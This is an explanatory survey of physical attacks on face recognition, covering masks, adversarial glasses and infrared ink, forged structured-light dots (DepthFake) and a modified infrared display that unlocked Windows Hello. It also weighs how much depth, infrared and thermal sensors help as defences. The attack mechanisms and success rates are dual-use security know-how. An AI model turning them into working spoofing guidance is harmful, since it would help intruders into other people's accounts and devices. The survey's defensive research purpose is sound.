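# Extra sensors and second biometric checks as defences against physical attacks on face recognition

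## How face recognition works and how it is attacked in the physical world

Face recognition automatically establishes or confirms a person's identity from their face. People use it to unlock phones, approve payments and pass through border gates. Many systems rely on the picture from a single ordinary camera, so anyone who can put something in front of that camera can try to change the result, for instance by holding up a photograph of somebody else or wearing glasses with a specially computed pattern. One possible defence is to collect more evidence. Extra sensors can measure the depth of a face, its appearance in infrared light or the way it reflects sound, and a second check can require a fingerprint, an iris or a voice. Whether these additions make an attack harder depends first on how recognition works and where it fails.

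### From camera to decision

*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) describes the usual sequence of steps. A camera takes a picture, and a face detector finds the face in it. Alignment software then rotates and scales the cropped face so that the eyes, nose and mouth sit in standard positions. Alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a well-known recognition model, from 98.87% to 99.63% on a standard benchmark.

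Many systems also run a liveness check to decide whether a live person is in front of the sensor. Technical standards call this presentation attack detection. The international standards body ISO (2023) counts anatomical features, involuntary reactions and deliberate behaviour as evidence of being alive. One example is the way skin and blood absorb light.

A neural network next turns the aligned face into a feature vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Its developers train it on thousands or millions of people's photographs until two pictures of one person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. The system stores one such list at enrolment as the user's template. On later visits the matcher, the part that does the comparing, scores the new vector *a* against the template *b*, commonly by cosine similarity:

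cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. The denominator divides out their lengths, so only their directions affect the score. If each face were represented by just two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0. The matcher accepts a face when the score reaches a threshold set by the operator. A higher threshold keeps out more strangers but also rejects more genuine users in bad light.

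A phone compares the face only with its owner's template. This is verification, in which the system tests a claimed identity. In identification, there is no claimed identity and the system compares the face with every template on a list, so false matches become more likely as the list grows. A matcher that wrongly accepts one stranger in a million is very safe on a phone, but a search through a million templates at the same setting produces one false match on average.

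Current matchers can work at a false match rate of one in a million, the default in the one-to-one matching test run by the US standards institute NIST. The algorithm ranked 112th on border photographs, out of more than 350 in the test, failed to match only 1.08% of genuine pairs, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* (March 2026). The false match rate applies to strangers who are not trying to fool the system.

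### Attacks in front of the camera

In the older kind of attack, called a presentation attack or spoofing, the attacker shows the sensor a fake or altered trait, such as a printed photo, a video on a screen, a mask or a moulded finger. The matcher works correctly, because the photo does look like the victim, but the assumption that a living person supplied the face is wrong.

A physical adversarial attack works on a different weakness. The attacker computes an object or a light pattern that misleads the recognition model, and places it on or near a real face before the camera captures it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, write the result as

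x_adv = (1 − M) · x + M · p

where *x* is the normal picture of the face, *p* is the pattern and *M* is a mask that holds a 1 for every pixel the pattern covers and a 0 everywhere else. Where M is 0 the pixel of the face survives; where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. (For projected light the formula is only approximate, since light adds to the skin underneath and does not cover it.) A digital attack, by contrast, adds a faint disturbance to every pixel of a stored image, x_adv = x + δ, which nobody can do to a scene in front of a lens. The failed assumption in the physical case is that only the right person's face can produce a vector close to the right person's template, or that a person's own face will always produce one.

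The two kinds of attack overlap in the standards. The testing part of the ISO standard (ISO, 2023) defines a presentation attack as presenting an artefact or human characteristics "in a fashion intended to interfere with system policy", which is broad enough to cover patterned glasses. The distinction is still useful because a check that looks for photographs and masks may not flag a live face wearing such glasses. The standard does not cover attacks behind the sensor, such as injection attacks, in which the attacker feeds false data into the system without showing anything to the camera.

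Wang and colleagues found 40 papers on physical adversarial attacks against face recognition, published between 2016 and 2024, and grouped them by medium. The largest group uses disguises, including stickers, make-up, and accessories such as hats, glasses and printed face masks. Others use infrared lamps or lasers, or visible light from projectors and lamps. Infrared attacks have become less useful because many cameras now have filters that block infrared.

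These attacks weaken when they move from the computer to the physical world, because printers change colours and skin bends. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Adversarial Camouflage*, using striped and chevron patterns computed to make people unrecognisable. In simulated pictures, the best pattern cut the average accuracy of ten recognition models to 26%. They then painted the patterns on 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs, including control shots. On real faces, the same pattern lowered average accuracy from 99.5% to 80.2%, while a random pattern lowered it to 94.9%. Half of the models, including all three built on the newer transformer design, stayed above 90%. The paint lowered similarity scores for all the models, but often not enough to push them below the threshold.

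In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) attacked a commercial face recognition camera, whose inner workings they did not know, by displaying patterns on a phone screen held near the face. Five volunteers each tried five patterns five times. The camera failed to identify the volunteer correctly in 56% of attempts, compared with 24 to 28% for three earlier attack methods shown in the same way. It still detected a face, and a black, white or random screen did not stop it from recognising the person. The attack broke the assumption that a stray object in the frame does not affect identification. However, five people is a very small sample, and the study did not test any proprietary defences. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a printed patch that, when worn, evaded a model even though it was designed with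 access only to the model's output scores.

### Impersonation and dodging

All three of these experiments tested dodging, which means avoiding being recognised as oneself. In impersonation, the attacker tries to be recognised as a particular other person. Wang and colleagues consider impersonation the more serious threat because it can unlock accounts and doors. It is also harder, because the pattern has to move the vector towards one chosen template, whereas a dodging pattern only has to move it away from the attacker's own.

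Where extra checks can help depends on whether a system is verifying a claimed identity or identifying a stranger. A bank can ask someone who claims to own an account for a fingerprint as well, but nobody can ask that of a passer-by on a street with surveillance cameras. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. *Article 3*, as published by the European Commission, defines biometric verification as a one-to-one comparison with data the person provided earlier, and remote identification as identifying people "without their active involvement". Extra sensors could in principle watch a passer-by too, but asking for a second trait requires the person's cooperation, so layered checks are mainly a defence against impersonation.

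Some cases fall in between, such as the European Commission's example of a camera at a stadium entrance that looks for banned visitors. The Commission does not count this camera as remote, because visitors step in front of it to get in. Staff there could also ask for a finger, but that would only help if the club held the fingerprints of the people it had banned. A second trait is more useful in checks for duplicate identity documents. An applicant who already holds a licence under another name has a strong reason to dodge recognition, and the office can take fingerprints from all applicants from the start.

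### The error rates, on invented numbers

Suppose a laboratory tests an office door that has a camera, a liveness check and then a matcher. All the counts below are invented.

| Who comes to the door | What happens | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 genuine users | The liveness check rejects 50 | BPCER: 50/1,000 = 5% |
| The 950 genuine users who get past it | The matcher rejects 19 | False non-match rate (FNMR): 19/950 = 2% |
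| 10,000 ordinary impostors with live faces and no disguise | The matcher accepts 1 | False match rate (FMR): 1/10,000 = 0.01% |
| 200 impostors with fakes | The liveness check passes 20 | APCER: 20/200 = 10% |
| The same 200 | The whole system accepts 15 | Spoof acceptance rate: 15/200 = 7.5% |

The ISO standard defines two error rates for the liveness check. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes the check accepts, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of real people it rejects. Making the check stricter lowers APCER and raises BPCER. Genuine users can be rejected at either stage, and 69 of the 1,000 (6.9%) do not get in.

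Five of the 20 fakes that passed the liveness check fail at the matcher, perhaps because they are poor likenesses. The last rate in the table counts the 15 that pass both checks, and it is the one an attacker cares about. Papers call it SFAR, IAPMR or IAPAR, with small differences in definition. The 2023 edition of the standard added another figure, RIAPAR. Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR* explains that it combines the success rate of attacks (here 7.5%) with the share of genuine users turned away (here 6.9%). A system therefore cannot score well on RIAPAR just by rejecting nearly everybody.

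The table shows that a false match rate of one in 10,000 does not indicate how well the door resists fakes, since about one faker in 13 gets through. The average over all fakes can also mislead. If 100 of the fakers brought printed photos, 100 brought masks, and all 20 fakes that passed the liveness check were masks, then the real APCER for masks is 20%, and an attacker who finds this out will use a mask. ISO gives a similar example with two systems and ten kinds of fake. One system catches every fake of nine kinds and none of the tenth, for an average of 90%, while the other catches 85% of every kind. The first has the better average but is the worse choice unless something keeps attackers from using the tenth kind. ISO also warns that error rates for one set of fakes cannot be applied to another, which limits every laboratory result about spoofing.

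### What defences can do with one camera

Most published defences against adversarial patterns use only the ordinary image. Some screen it for suspicious regions. SentiNet, one of the methods Wang and colleagues describe, finds the region that most influences the network's decision, pastes it onto clean images and raises an alarm if it causes errors there too. Others repair the image by removing the suspected patch and filling in what was probably underneath. A third approach, adversarial training, adds attacked images to the training data. One such method held up better against patterned eyeglass frames, but Wang and colleagues consider it uncertain whether models trained this way withstand unfamiliar attacks. Certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee against patterns within stated limits, have hardly been tried on faces.

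Kilany and Mahfouz write that adversarial training protects a model against particular attacks but leaves it open to others, and often lowers accuracy on untouched photographs. Researchers have found ways to evade many detectors of manipulated images. Detectors for manipulated faces have worked only under narrow conditions, with the same limited set of people in training and testing. FaceGuard, a separate module that detects and cleans manipulated images without altering the matcher, preserved accuracy for legitimate users, but such modules depend on their designers having modelled the right attacks.

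Kilany and Mahfouz's comparison tested every defence against digital changes to pixels, but none against an object worn in front of a camera. There is less evidence on defences against physical patterns than the number of defence papers suggests. More has been published on phone spoofing, but *Exploring the Security of Mobile Face Recognition* (2025), a review of attacks and liveness checks, still describes phone systems as vulnerable to a broad range of attacks and lists controlled laboratory conditions among the weaknesses of the tests.

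### Two proposals without an experiment

Wang and colleagues conclude in their survey that visual information alone may no longer be enough, and they briefly suggest two additions. One is to combine the camera image with depth, infrared imaging and sound, so that several sensors measure the same face. The other is "multi-level biometric verification", which would also check the person's fingerprint, iris or voice. They report no experiments for either suggestion and cite none.

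Using several sensors on one face helps if no single object can fool all of them at once. That is plausible for a flat photograph in front of a depth camera, but much less so for a live attacker wearing an adversarial accessory, whose face has real depth and real skin. The added sensors can also be attacked, and the attacks that Wang and colleagues catalogue include glasses designed to fool near-infrared recognition and light patterns aimed at 3D face recognition. Checking a second biometric trait helps if the attacker has to obtain and fake it separately, and if the system requires both traits to match.

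Kilany and Mahfouz count extra modalities among the promising defences, and give the example of a liveness check that needs only a phone's speaker and microphone. But they also report that systems combining a camera with other sensors can still fail when an attacker targets only one input.

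## Depth cameras

A colour camera records almost the same image from a face and from a good photograph of it. A depth camera measures the distance to each point in view, so it shows that the photograph is flat. This makes it an obvious sensor to add to face recognition, and some phones and door-entry systems already have one.

### Measuring distance with light

Depth cameras for face recognition use one of three methods, according to *DepthFake* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2023). One is time of flight, in which the camera sends out infrared light and times its return. For a face half a metre away, the round trip takes about 3.3 nanoseconds. Light from the tip of the nose, 2 cm closer, returns about 0.13 nanoseconds earlier, so the camera needs very precise timing.

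A stereo camera has two lenses side by side, and its software looks for the same point in both pictures. The closer the point is, the more its position differs between the pictures. Matching points works well on a surface with plenty of marks and less well on smooth skin, where one patch looks much like the next.

A structured light camera avoids that problem by replacing one of the lenses with a projector, which casts a pattern of infrared dots onto the face to serve as the marks. Wu and colleagues say this is the most widely used method in face authentication because it is cheap, has high resolution and does not depend on visible light. Apple's Face ID uses it.

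The distance comes from similar triangles. Suppose the projector sits a distance L (the baseline) to one side of an infrared camera with focal length f, measured in pixels. A dot lands on a surface at distance d. The projector, the camera and the dot form a triangle with base L and height d. Inside the camera there is a smaller triangle of the same shape, with height f and base s, where s is the number of pixels between the place where the dot appears and the place where it would appear if the surface were infinitely far away. The sides are in proportion, so s/f = L/d, which gives

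s = L·f / d

The manufacturer projects the dots once onto a flat reference plane at a known distance d_ref and stores the picture. When a face later appears at an unknown distance d_t, the camera compares the new position of each dot with the stored one. The shift is the difference between the two values of s:

Δx = L·f/d_ref − L·f/d_t

Dividing by L·f and rearranging gives 1/d_t = 1/d_ref − Δx/(L·f). Putting the right-hand side over a common denominator and turning both sides upside down gives

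d_t = d_ref·L·f / (L·f − d_ref·Δx)

For example, with a reference plane at 0.5 m, a baseline of 7.5 cm and a focal length of 580 pixels, L·f is 0.075 × 580 = 43.5. A dot that has shifted by 5 pixels lies at 0.5 × 43.5 / (43.5 − 0.5 × 5) = 21.75/41, or about 0.53 m, which is 3 cm behind the reference plane. Points in front of the plane shift the other way. If a person's cheeks are on the reference plane, the dots there do not shift, while a dot on the tip of the nose, 2 cm in front, shifts by about 3.6 pixels.

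The same calculation for thousands of dots produces a depth map, in which a real face has a raised nose and sunken eye sockets. A print held on the reference plane produces no shift. Bringing it closer shifts all the dots by the same amount, tilting it makes the shift grow evenly from one edge to the other, and bending it adds a smooth curve. None of these changes gives the print a raised nose or sunken eye sockets. A phone or tablet screen is also flat, whatever face it displays.

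### Photos and screens

In the typical commercial system that Wu and colleagues describe, the liveness check examines both the colour image and the depth image. The colour image can reveal a fake by its edges, its texture or the interference patterns of a screen, and the depth image can reveal one that is too flat. The matcher then compares only the colour image, because it has the higher resolution, so depth does not help to tell one person from another. According to Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*, Face ID also uses depth for matching, by turning the depth map and an infrared image into a mathematical description that it compares with the enrolled one.

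Depth cameras work well against flat fakes. Speight's *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* reports that the British consumer organisation Which? has tested 208 phones since October 2022, and that a printed photo of the owner easily fooled 133 of them (64%). The yearly failure rate was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. Most Android phones use a single ordinary camera for face unlock. Speight describes Face ID, and the 3D systems on "Pro" models from makers such as Honor, as much harder to trick. TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) reports a similar share from tests by the Consumers' Association, where a photo unlocked 92 of 133 phones still on sale.

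These tests cover finished products, which differ in more than their sensors. Some phones also stop photos without measuring depth. Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 apply machine learning to an ordinary flat image, yet they meet Android's strictest biometric security class, which makes them suitable for banking and payments. Samsung's Galaxy S26 series also passed the latest Which? tests, after the S25 range failed. A depth camera reliably stops photos, but good software on a single camera can sometimes do the same.

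Honor told Which? that photos, videos or silicone masks can trick 2D face recognition, which it regards as a convenience. For banking, it recommends its phones with 3D recognition. Fairphone said that its 2D face unlock is in Android's lowest biometric class, so the operating system blocks it in financial apps.

### Masks

A depth camera measures shape, and a good mask has the right shape, so it is wrong to assume that only a living face has the relief of a face. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *UiAs*, cite a manufacturing accuracy of about 1.66 mm for recent custom masks. With the illustrative camera above, an error of that size would move a dot by only about 0.3 pixels. A mask also moves with the person wearing it and takes on body heat, so a check for movement or temperature may not expose it either.

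Laboratory results on masks vary widely with the masks and the test. *Robust Face Liveness Detection for Biometric Authentication using Single Image* (2025) cites an early experiment by Erdogmus and colleagues on a set of 3D masks. They measured error as the average of the share of fakes accepted and the share of real people rejected. Their detector's error was 0.95% on colour images and 1.27% on depth images, so depth was no better than colour for detecting these masks.

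A harder test leaves one type of fake out of the training data and then checks whether the detector catches it. *Biometric Face Presentation Attack Detection with Multi-Channel Convolutional Neural Network* (2019) ran this test on a detector that combined greyscale, depth, infrared and thermal images. In this test, the detector stopped every paper mask and artificial head but let through 5.04% of flexible masks, compared with 28% and 56% for two older methods. The results do not show how well depth works alone, because the detector used all four sensors and the thermal camera was the most accurate of them on its own.

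Custom silicone masks often fool the matcher too. *Robust Face Liveness Detection* cites tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues in which three well-known recognition networks accepted such masks as the person they imitated in 22.6%, 42.1% and 57.9% of cases.

Chen and colleagues tested masks on 12 consumer phone and tablet models, three from each of four manufacturers. They enrolled a user on every device, then had another person wear a mask of that user and make 30 attempts on each. The mask attacks succeeded 64.17% of the time on average, ranging from 36.67% for the most resistant manufacturer to 83.33% for the least resistant. Photos and other flat fakes failed on all four manufacturers' devices.

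Chen and colleagues withheld the makers' names and did not say which devices had depth cameras, so readers cannot tell how much of the failure was due to depth sensing. They also describe only one mask modelled on a particular person's face, so the attacks may have had a single victim. Such a mask costs about $2,000.

The results are still far from the figures manufacturers advertise, which are false match rates for ordinary strangers. Apple puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone else's phone with Face ID at less than one in a million, and higher for twins, siblings and children under 13. Face ID allows five failed attempts before it requires a passcode, so the chance that any of five random strangers could unlock a phone is about five in a million. If a mask worked on 36.67% of attempts, and each attempt were independent, the chance of success within five attempts would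 be about 90%. Real attempts are probably not independent, since a phone that has rejected a mask once may well reject it again, but a limit on attempts still gives less protection against a good mask than against a stranger.

Apple says that Face ID uses neural networks to protect against masks. MITRE's *CVE-2021-30863* (2021), an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, records that a 3D model built to look like the enrolled user might be able to unlock a device with Face ID. According to iMore's *Apple says it has improved Face ID security*, the flaw affected devices from the iPhone X to the iPhone 12, as well as two iPad Pro models. Apple credited the discovery to a researcher at an Ant Financial security laboratory and fixed the flaw in iOS 15 by improving the software that detects fakes. The fix did not change the depth camera, which suggests that stopping masks depends at least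 as much on how the software interprets the depth map as on the sensor.

### Forging the dots

Wu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use a flat photo by also forging its depth. Their attack, DepthFake, uses software to estimate the relief of the victim's face from one public photo. It then reverses the structured-light formula to calculate how far each projected dot would shift on the real face, and an infrared projector puts dots in those positions on a printed copy. The camera measures the expected shifts and calculates the relief of a face from the flat print. Wu and colleagues also made small changes to the print to get past the part of the liveness check that reads the colour image.

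The tests used the faces of 50 people, 40 from two public collections and 10 volunteers, with 1,000 video frames per person. The camera was a commercial structured-light model, and the liveness checks came from three companies. The table gives the share of frames that passed.

| Liveness check | Depth only | Depth and colour |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent Cloud | 73.3% | 55.5% |
| Baidu Cloud | 68.8% | 48.0% |
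| 3DiVi | 96.0% | 68.5% |
| Overall, as reported in the results | 79.4% | 57.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a 59.4% success rate against the depth and colour checks together, but the figures for the three companies average about 57.4%. By either figure, adding the colour check stopped roughly another fifth of the frames. Success against both checks was higher for the ten volunteers, between 61% and 78%, because some pictures in the public collections were poor.

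In a test with ten users, the matcher accepted every fake that had passed the liveness check. Stricter settings reduced the success rate, but when Wu and colleagues set every liveness threshold to 0.8 on a scale up to 1, between 47.5% and 78.9% of the frames with volunteers still passed.

The team then attacked a complete access-control device, a Baidu kit of a type used at Chinese airports, metro stations and banks. A demonstration page, *Spoofing 3D Face Authentication with A Single Photo*, shows the kit admitting a legitimate user, rejecting a plain photo and accepting DepthFake. The attack passed in 61.16% of frames on average over ten people, with individual rates from 45.5% to 82%. The longest run of successful frames was between 6 and 26, depending on the person, which matters because a device could require several in a row.

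These percentages are shares of video frames, so they don't give the chance that one attempt opens a door. The attack also needs a projector and a print in front of the device, which would be hard to hide from a guard. Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker can get a camera of the same model and see the scores of the colour liveness check. A criminal may not have those scores, but anyone can buy the camera.

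Buying the same camera helped because the dot pattern was fixed. The system treated any dots the camera detected as its own and their shifts as the shape of a real surface. If every unit of a model projects the same constant pattern, anyone with one unit can learn that pattern and forge the shifts. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend random patterns. An attacker who does not know the current pattern cannot work out where the dots should go, and dots from an old pattern would produce a jumble instead of a face. Wu and colleagues also suggest checking how much of the picture contains depth, because a small projector cannot cover the whole scene. They did not test either remedy.

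Apple had described a similar measure before DepthFake. Apple's *FaceID Security Guide*, for phones with the A11 chip, describes a camera that projects more than 30,000 infrared dots in a random pattern specific to each device, and takes depth maps and flat infrared images in a random order. Apple's *Biometric security* still lists both measures.

A pattern specific to one device stops an attacker who buys another phone of the same model. It would be weaker against someone who has stolen the phone itself, if the pattern stayed the same and the thief could record it. Randomising the order of the pictures makes this harder, because the attacker would also have to know which kind of picture comes next. A patent application by Prakash (2019), *Biometric Authentication Techniques*, describes a device that verifies such a pseudo-random sequence, or a special probing pattern of dots, before it accepts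 a face, but an application does not prove that any product works this way. Wu and colleagues name Face ID as an example of structured light but did not attack it, so the remedy has no published test in this case. Random dots would not stop a mask either, because a mask bends any projected pattern much as a real face would.

### Altering a live face

Photos, masks and forged dots all replace the live face, whereas a physical adversarial attack keeps it, along with the three-dimensional shape that a depth camera looks for. The attack's success depends on whether the attacker can change the depth map just enough to make the matcher identify the face as another person's.

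In *Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition*, presented at the 2023 CVPR computer vision conference, Li, Li and colleagues attacked matchers that compare the 3D shape itself. The structured light system they tested projected stripes instead of dots. They distorted the measured shape either by altering the stripes, which requires control of the system's own projector, or by adding light to the face with a second projector. In simulation, 95% of dodging attempts and 47% of impersonation attempts succeeded. On ten real people, the figures were 90% and 40%.

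The failed assumption is again that the light reaching the camera comes only from the system's own projector and gives the true shape of the face. But the results are weak evidence about commercial products, because Li and colleagues built the system themselves from an industrial camera and home projectors, and trained its matchers on modest collections of 3D faces, the largest with a little over 400 people. Simulated impersonations succeeded 26% to 62% of the time, depending on the matcher. Dodging patterns computed for one matcher worked on another 17% to 54% of the time, so an attacker who does not know which matcher is in use would do much worse than the main reported success rates.

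*Ghost Attack* (2026) also uses light, through Pepper's ghost, a nineteenth-century stage illusion that makes a reflected image seem to float in space. The paper reports high success against five open-source recognition models and claims that some 3D sensors also cannot distinguish a reflected image from a direct source of light. The success figures are for the recognition models, so they do not show how often a depth camera would fail.

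The strongest evidence against commercial depth systems comes from *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The attack uses 3D-printed pieces that cover part of the attacker's face, with a shape and colouring computed so that a recognition model identifies the attacker as the victim. Earlier flat stickers and patches look wrong in depth and infrared images, but a printed piece is three-dimensional and sits on a real face. A system that treats a plausible face shape as proof that the face is unaltered can therefore be fooled.

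In tests with 50 pairs of attacker and victim, the printed pieces raised the average similarity score on three commercial recognition services from about 9–24 to 75–84 out of 100. Four commercial liveness services, which checked pictures and had no depth cameras, passed 41 to 48 of the 50 attackers. The team also tested four devices with depth cameras: two phones, and two access-control systems that also had infrared cameras. One device accepted 23 of 50 attackers, and the others accepted 6, 7 and 3 out of 10.

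Yang and colleagues did not say which result belongs to which device, so it is unclear whether the infrared cameras helped. Ten pairs is also a small sample. The device tested with 50 pairs, which ordinary people could buy, is more informative because the researchers reported its two stages separately. Its matcher accepted 33 attackers, and its liveness check, which used a depth camera, then stopped 10 of them.

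Borsukiewicz and colleagues point out that these pieces require specialised 3D printing and an exact fit to the wearer's face, which makes them impractical for everyday use. That is a real obstacle for a casual thief but a much smaller one for someone targeting a single valuable account.

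## Infrared cameras

Many laptops and door terminals have a near-infrared camera as their extra sensor instead of a more expensive depth camera. Near-infrared light lies just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum. Researchers and manufacturers long thought these cameras were hard to fool because ordinary screens cannot display images in near-infrared light.

### A face at 850 nanometres

Near-infrared face cameras mostly work at a wavelength of about 850 nanometres, while visible light ends at about 700. The device shines small infrared lamps on the face and photographs the reflection, which is called active imaging. People cannot see the infrared light, and the picture looks much the same by day and by night. *Red Bleed* (Hu, Wang and Chang, 2025) examined the camera modules of three laptop makers and found that the lamps in all of them flash at half the camera's frame rate. Every other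 frame is therefore taken with the lamps off, which would let the software subtract sunlight and other stray infrared.

Skin looks smoother and more uniform in near-infrared light than in a colour photo. Melanin and blood, which give skin and lips their colour, absorb much less light at 850 nanometres than at visible wavelengths, so people of different complexions look more alike. Most make-up is also less visible.

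Printed pictures also look different in near-infrared. In *Accessorize in the Dark*, Cohen and Sharif printed the full range of greys from 0 (black) to 255 (white) and photographed the sheet in near-infrared, where the values ranged only from about 40 to 180. Colour prints can lose even more contrast, since many coloured inks barely absorb infrared.

Ordinary screens look black to an infrared camera, so it cannot pick up a video of the victim that an attacker plays on a phone. An LCD filters a white backlight that emits almost no light at 850 nanometres, and when Hu and colleagues photographed one with an infrared camera, the image was completely black. According to Hu and colleagues, people trusted infrared face recognition because they assumed no company would build a display whose light is invisible to the human eye.

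### What thermal cameras add

Thermal cameras also record infrared, but at much longer wavelengths, and they need no lamp because the body itself emits the light. A warm object radiates most strongly at a wavelength, in micrometres, of about 2,898 divided by its temperature in kelvins. For skin at 34 °C (307 kelvins), this is about 9.4 micrometres, eleven times the wavelength of a near-infrared lamp. A near-infrared camera measures how much lamplight a surface reflects, while a thermal camera mainly measures how warm the surface is.

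Thermal imaging is a useful liveness check. A print has the temperature of the room or the hand holding it, and a screen usually appears as a warm rectangle without the warm forehead and cooler nose of a real face. The thermal camera was the most accurate single sensor in the 2019 four-sensor test, but a mask warmed by the wearer's face may still pass.

Thermal cameras could also reveal some adversarial accessories. Glass and plastic block the heat of the skin behind them, so patterned glasses would show up as a cool band across the eyes. Ordinary glasses would look the same, so a system that rejected faces with this band would also reject people wearing ordinary glasses. A thin layer of make-up or ink soon takes on the skin's temperature and might not show. Thermal sensors also cost more than ordinary camera chips and usually have fewer pixels, and the heat pattern of a face changes with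 exercise and cold weather.

### Adversarial glasses and invisible ink

Ordinary screens look black to an infrared camera, but this gives no protection against a live attacker with an adversarial accessory, who doesn't need a display. There was still reason to expect infrared matchers to resist such attacks, because earlier research had linked smaller inputs to greater resistance. An infrared image has one brightness value per pixel where a colour image has three, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 50,176 numbers instead of 150,528. Infrared pictures also vary less with the lighting, which should make an odd one easier to notice.

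Cohen and Sharif tested this expectation in their paper for the 2023 ESORICS security conference. They computed grey patterns for glasses frames, covering 8% of the picture, and three people wore the printed frames in a dark room with infrared lamps. The matchers compared each infrared picture with a gallery of ordinary colour photos, one per person, and named the person with the highest cosine similarity. The full gallery held the three wearers and 358 people from a public collection.

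The team built six matchers from four neural networks, trying one of the networks with three gallery sizes. The matchers named the right person in 91.1% to 99.85% of unaltered pictures, even though the three wearers had plain frames on. Each wearer then made one dodging attempt against every matcher and one attempt to impersonate a randomly chosen victim, with ten pictures per attempt. On average, 98.33% of the dodging pictures and 77.77% of the impersonation pictures succeeded. The lowest dodging average for any matcher was 93.33%, slightly below the 96.66% in the paper's abstract.

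The average impersonation success rate covers widely varying results. Of the 18 impersonations, 14 worked in at least seven of ten pictures and two never worked. This variation matters most for the one matcher with adversarial training. It still failed to recognise the wearer in 96.66% of dodging pictures, but impersonation succeeded in only 36.66% of pictures. That rate comes from one wearer who succeeded in all ten pictures, one who succeeded once and one who never did. Three pairs of people are too few to say how much the training helps.

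The attackers knew everything about the matcher they were fooling. When Cohen and Sharif tried glasses made for one matcher on a different one, impersonation succeeded in between 0% and 36.66% of pictures, and never when the ResNeSt network was either the original or the new target. The matchers also had no minimum score, so they picked the highest-scoring person even if the match was poor, whereas a phone or a bank would reject a poor match. In one respect, impersonation was harder than it would be at someone else's phone, because the wearers were in the gallery and the target had to score higher than the wearer. None of the tests included a liveness check.

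*Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (Xie, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack using a transparent ink that absorbs infrared. Inked skin looks normal to a person but has dark patches in the infrared image, so a guard who might notice patterned glasses would not see the ink. The software that chose the shape and position of four patches needed only the matcher's answers and probabilities.

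On stored images from three public collections of 725, 150 and 80 people, the simulated patches succeeded in about 79% of dodging attempts and 52% of impersonation attempts, averaged over four matchers. The paper's text gives 65.45% for dodging, but that is the average for dodging and impersonation combined. For the physical test, the team filmed a moving face for 35 seconds and counted the frames in which the attack succeeded. They compared their ink with Cohen and Sharif's glasses and with ink at random places.

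| Matcher | Computed ink | Glasses | Random ink |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeSt | 95.42% | 100.00% | 90.91% |
| LightCNN | 83.49% | 55.44% | 28.86% |
| LightCNN-DVG | 80.05% | 22.54% | 13.89% |
| LightCNN-Rob (adversarially trained) | 70.82% | 78.74% | 50.28% |
| Average, as reported | 82.46% | 64.18% | 45.84% |

Ink in random places worked on almost half the frames, so much of the effect comes from darkening parts of the face. The computed ink was far better than the glasses on two matchers and somewhat worse on the other two. Xie and colleagues do not state how many people wore the ink. They tested only 850-nanometre cameras and warn that the patches might look different on a camera at another wavelength. For physical impersonation, they report that the score of the wearer's true identity fell, but not the share of frames in which the matcher identified the wearer as the victim. The physical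 evidence is therefore much stronger for dodging than for impersonation.

A colour camera beside the infrared one should help against this attack, since the ink leaves the colour picture unchanged. A matcher run on that picture would reject the attacker's own face. The colour camera would not help if it were used only to confirm that a live face is present, because the attacker has one.

### Red Bleed

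Windows Hello is Microsoft's system for signing in to a Windows computer with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. Its face recognition uses a module with infrared lamps, an infrared camera and a colour camera. Until April 2025, the default setting relied on the infrared camera alone. Hu and colleagues found that sign-in still worked with foil over the colour camera. It also worked with the module's own lamps covered, as long as another infrared lamp lit the face.

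SySS (2017), a security company, got past Windows Hello with a paper print of a near-infrared photo of the user, on several versions of Windows 10 and different hardware. Microsoft's *KB5005478—Windows Hello CVE-2021-34466* (2021) addressed a flaw that let an attacker replay an infrared image through a false USB camera. A still infrared photo no longer worked when Hu and colleagues tried one, and they believe Microsoft had started checking how the face changes over time.

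The team therefore built a display for moving infrared images by modifying an LCD panel to work at 850 nanometres. The parts were all on general sale and cost less than $400 in total. The 5.5-inch panel is much smaller than a face, but a single camera cannot tell a small face nearby from a large one further away.

The researchers recorded infrared video of 22 volunteers from seven countries, aged from their twenties to their sixties, and enrolled their real faces in Windows. They then played the videos to modules from HP, Lenovo and Dell, attached to a laptop running Windows 11 with default settings. All 1,320 attempts succeeded, 20 per volunteer on each module. The system treated a moving infrared face as real because its design was based on the false assumption that no screen could show one.

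An attacker needs hands-on access to the computer and two or three seconds of well-lit infrared video of the user, which is hard to record without the user noticing. Recording quality also matters: in an earlier trial with one volunteer, video from the HP module's own low-resolution camera unlocked the sharper Lenovo module only 55% of the time.

To avoid the need for infrared video, Hu and colleagues trained a model to turn ordinary colour video into infrared video. They tested the converted video only on the HP module, again with 20 attempts for each volunteer. It succeeded in 430 of 440 attempts, or 97.73%. The paper's results give this figure, but its introduction gives 97.93%. All 10 failures were among the 20 attempts with one white American volunteer. The researchers suspect that the attack worked less well for this volunteer because almost everyone in the training pictures was from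 Asia.

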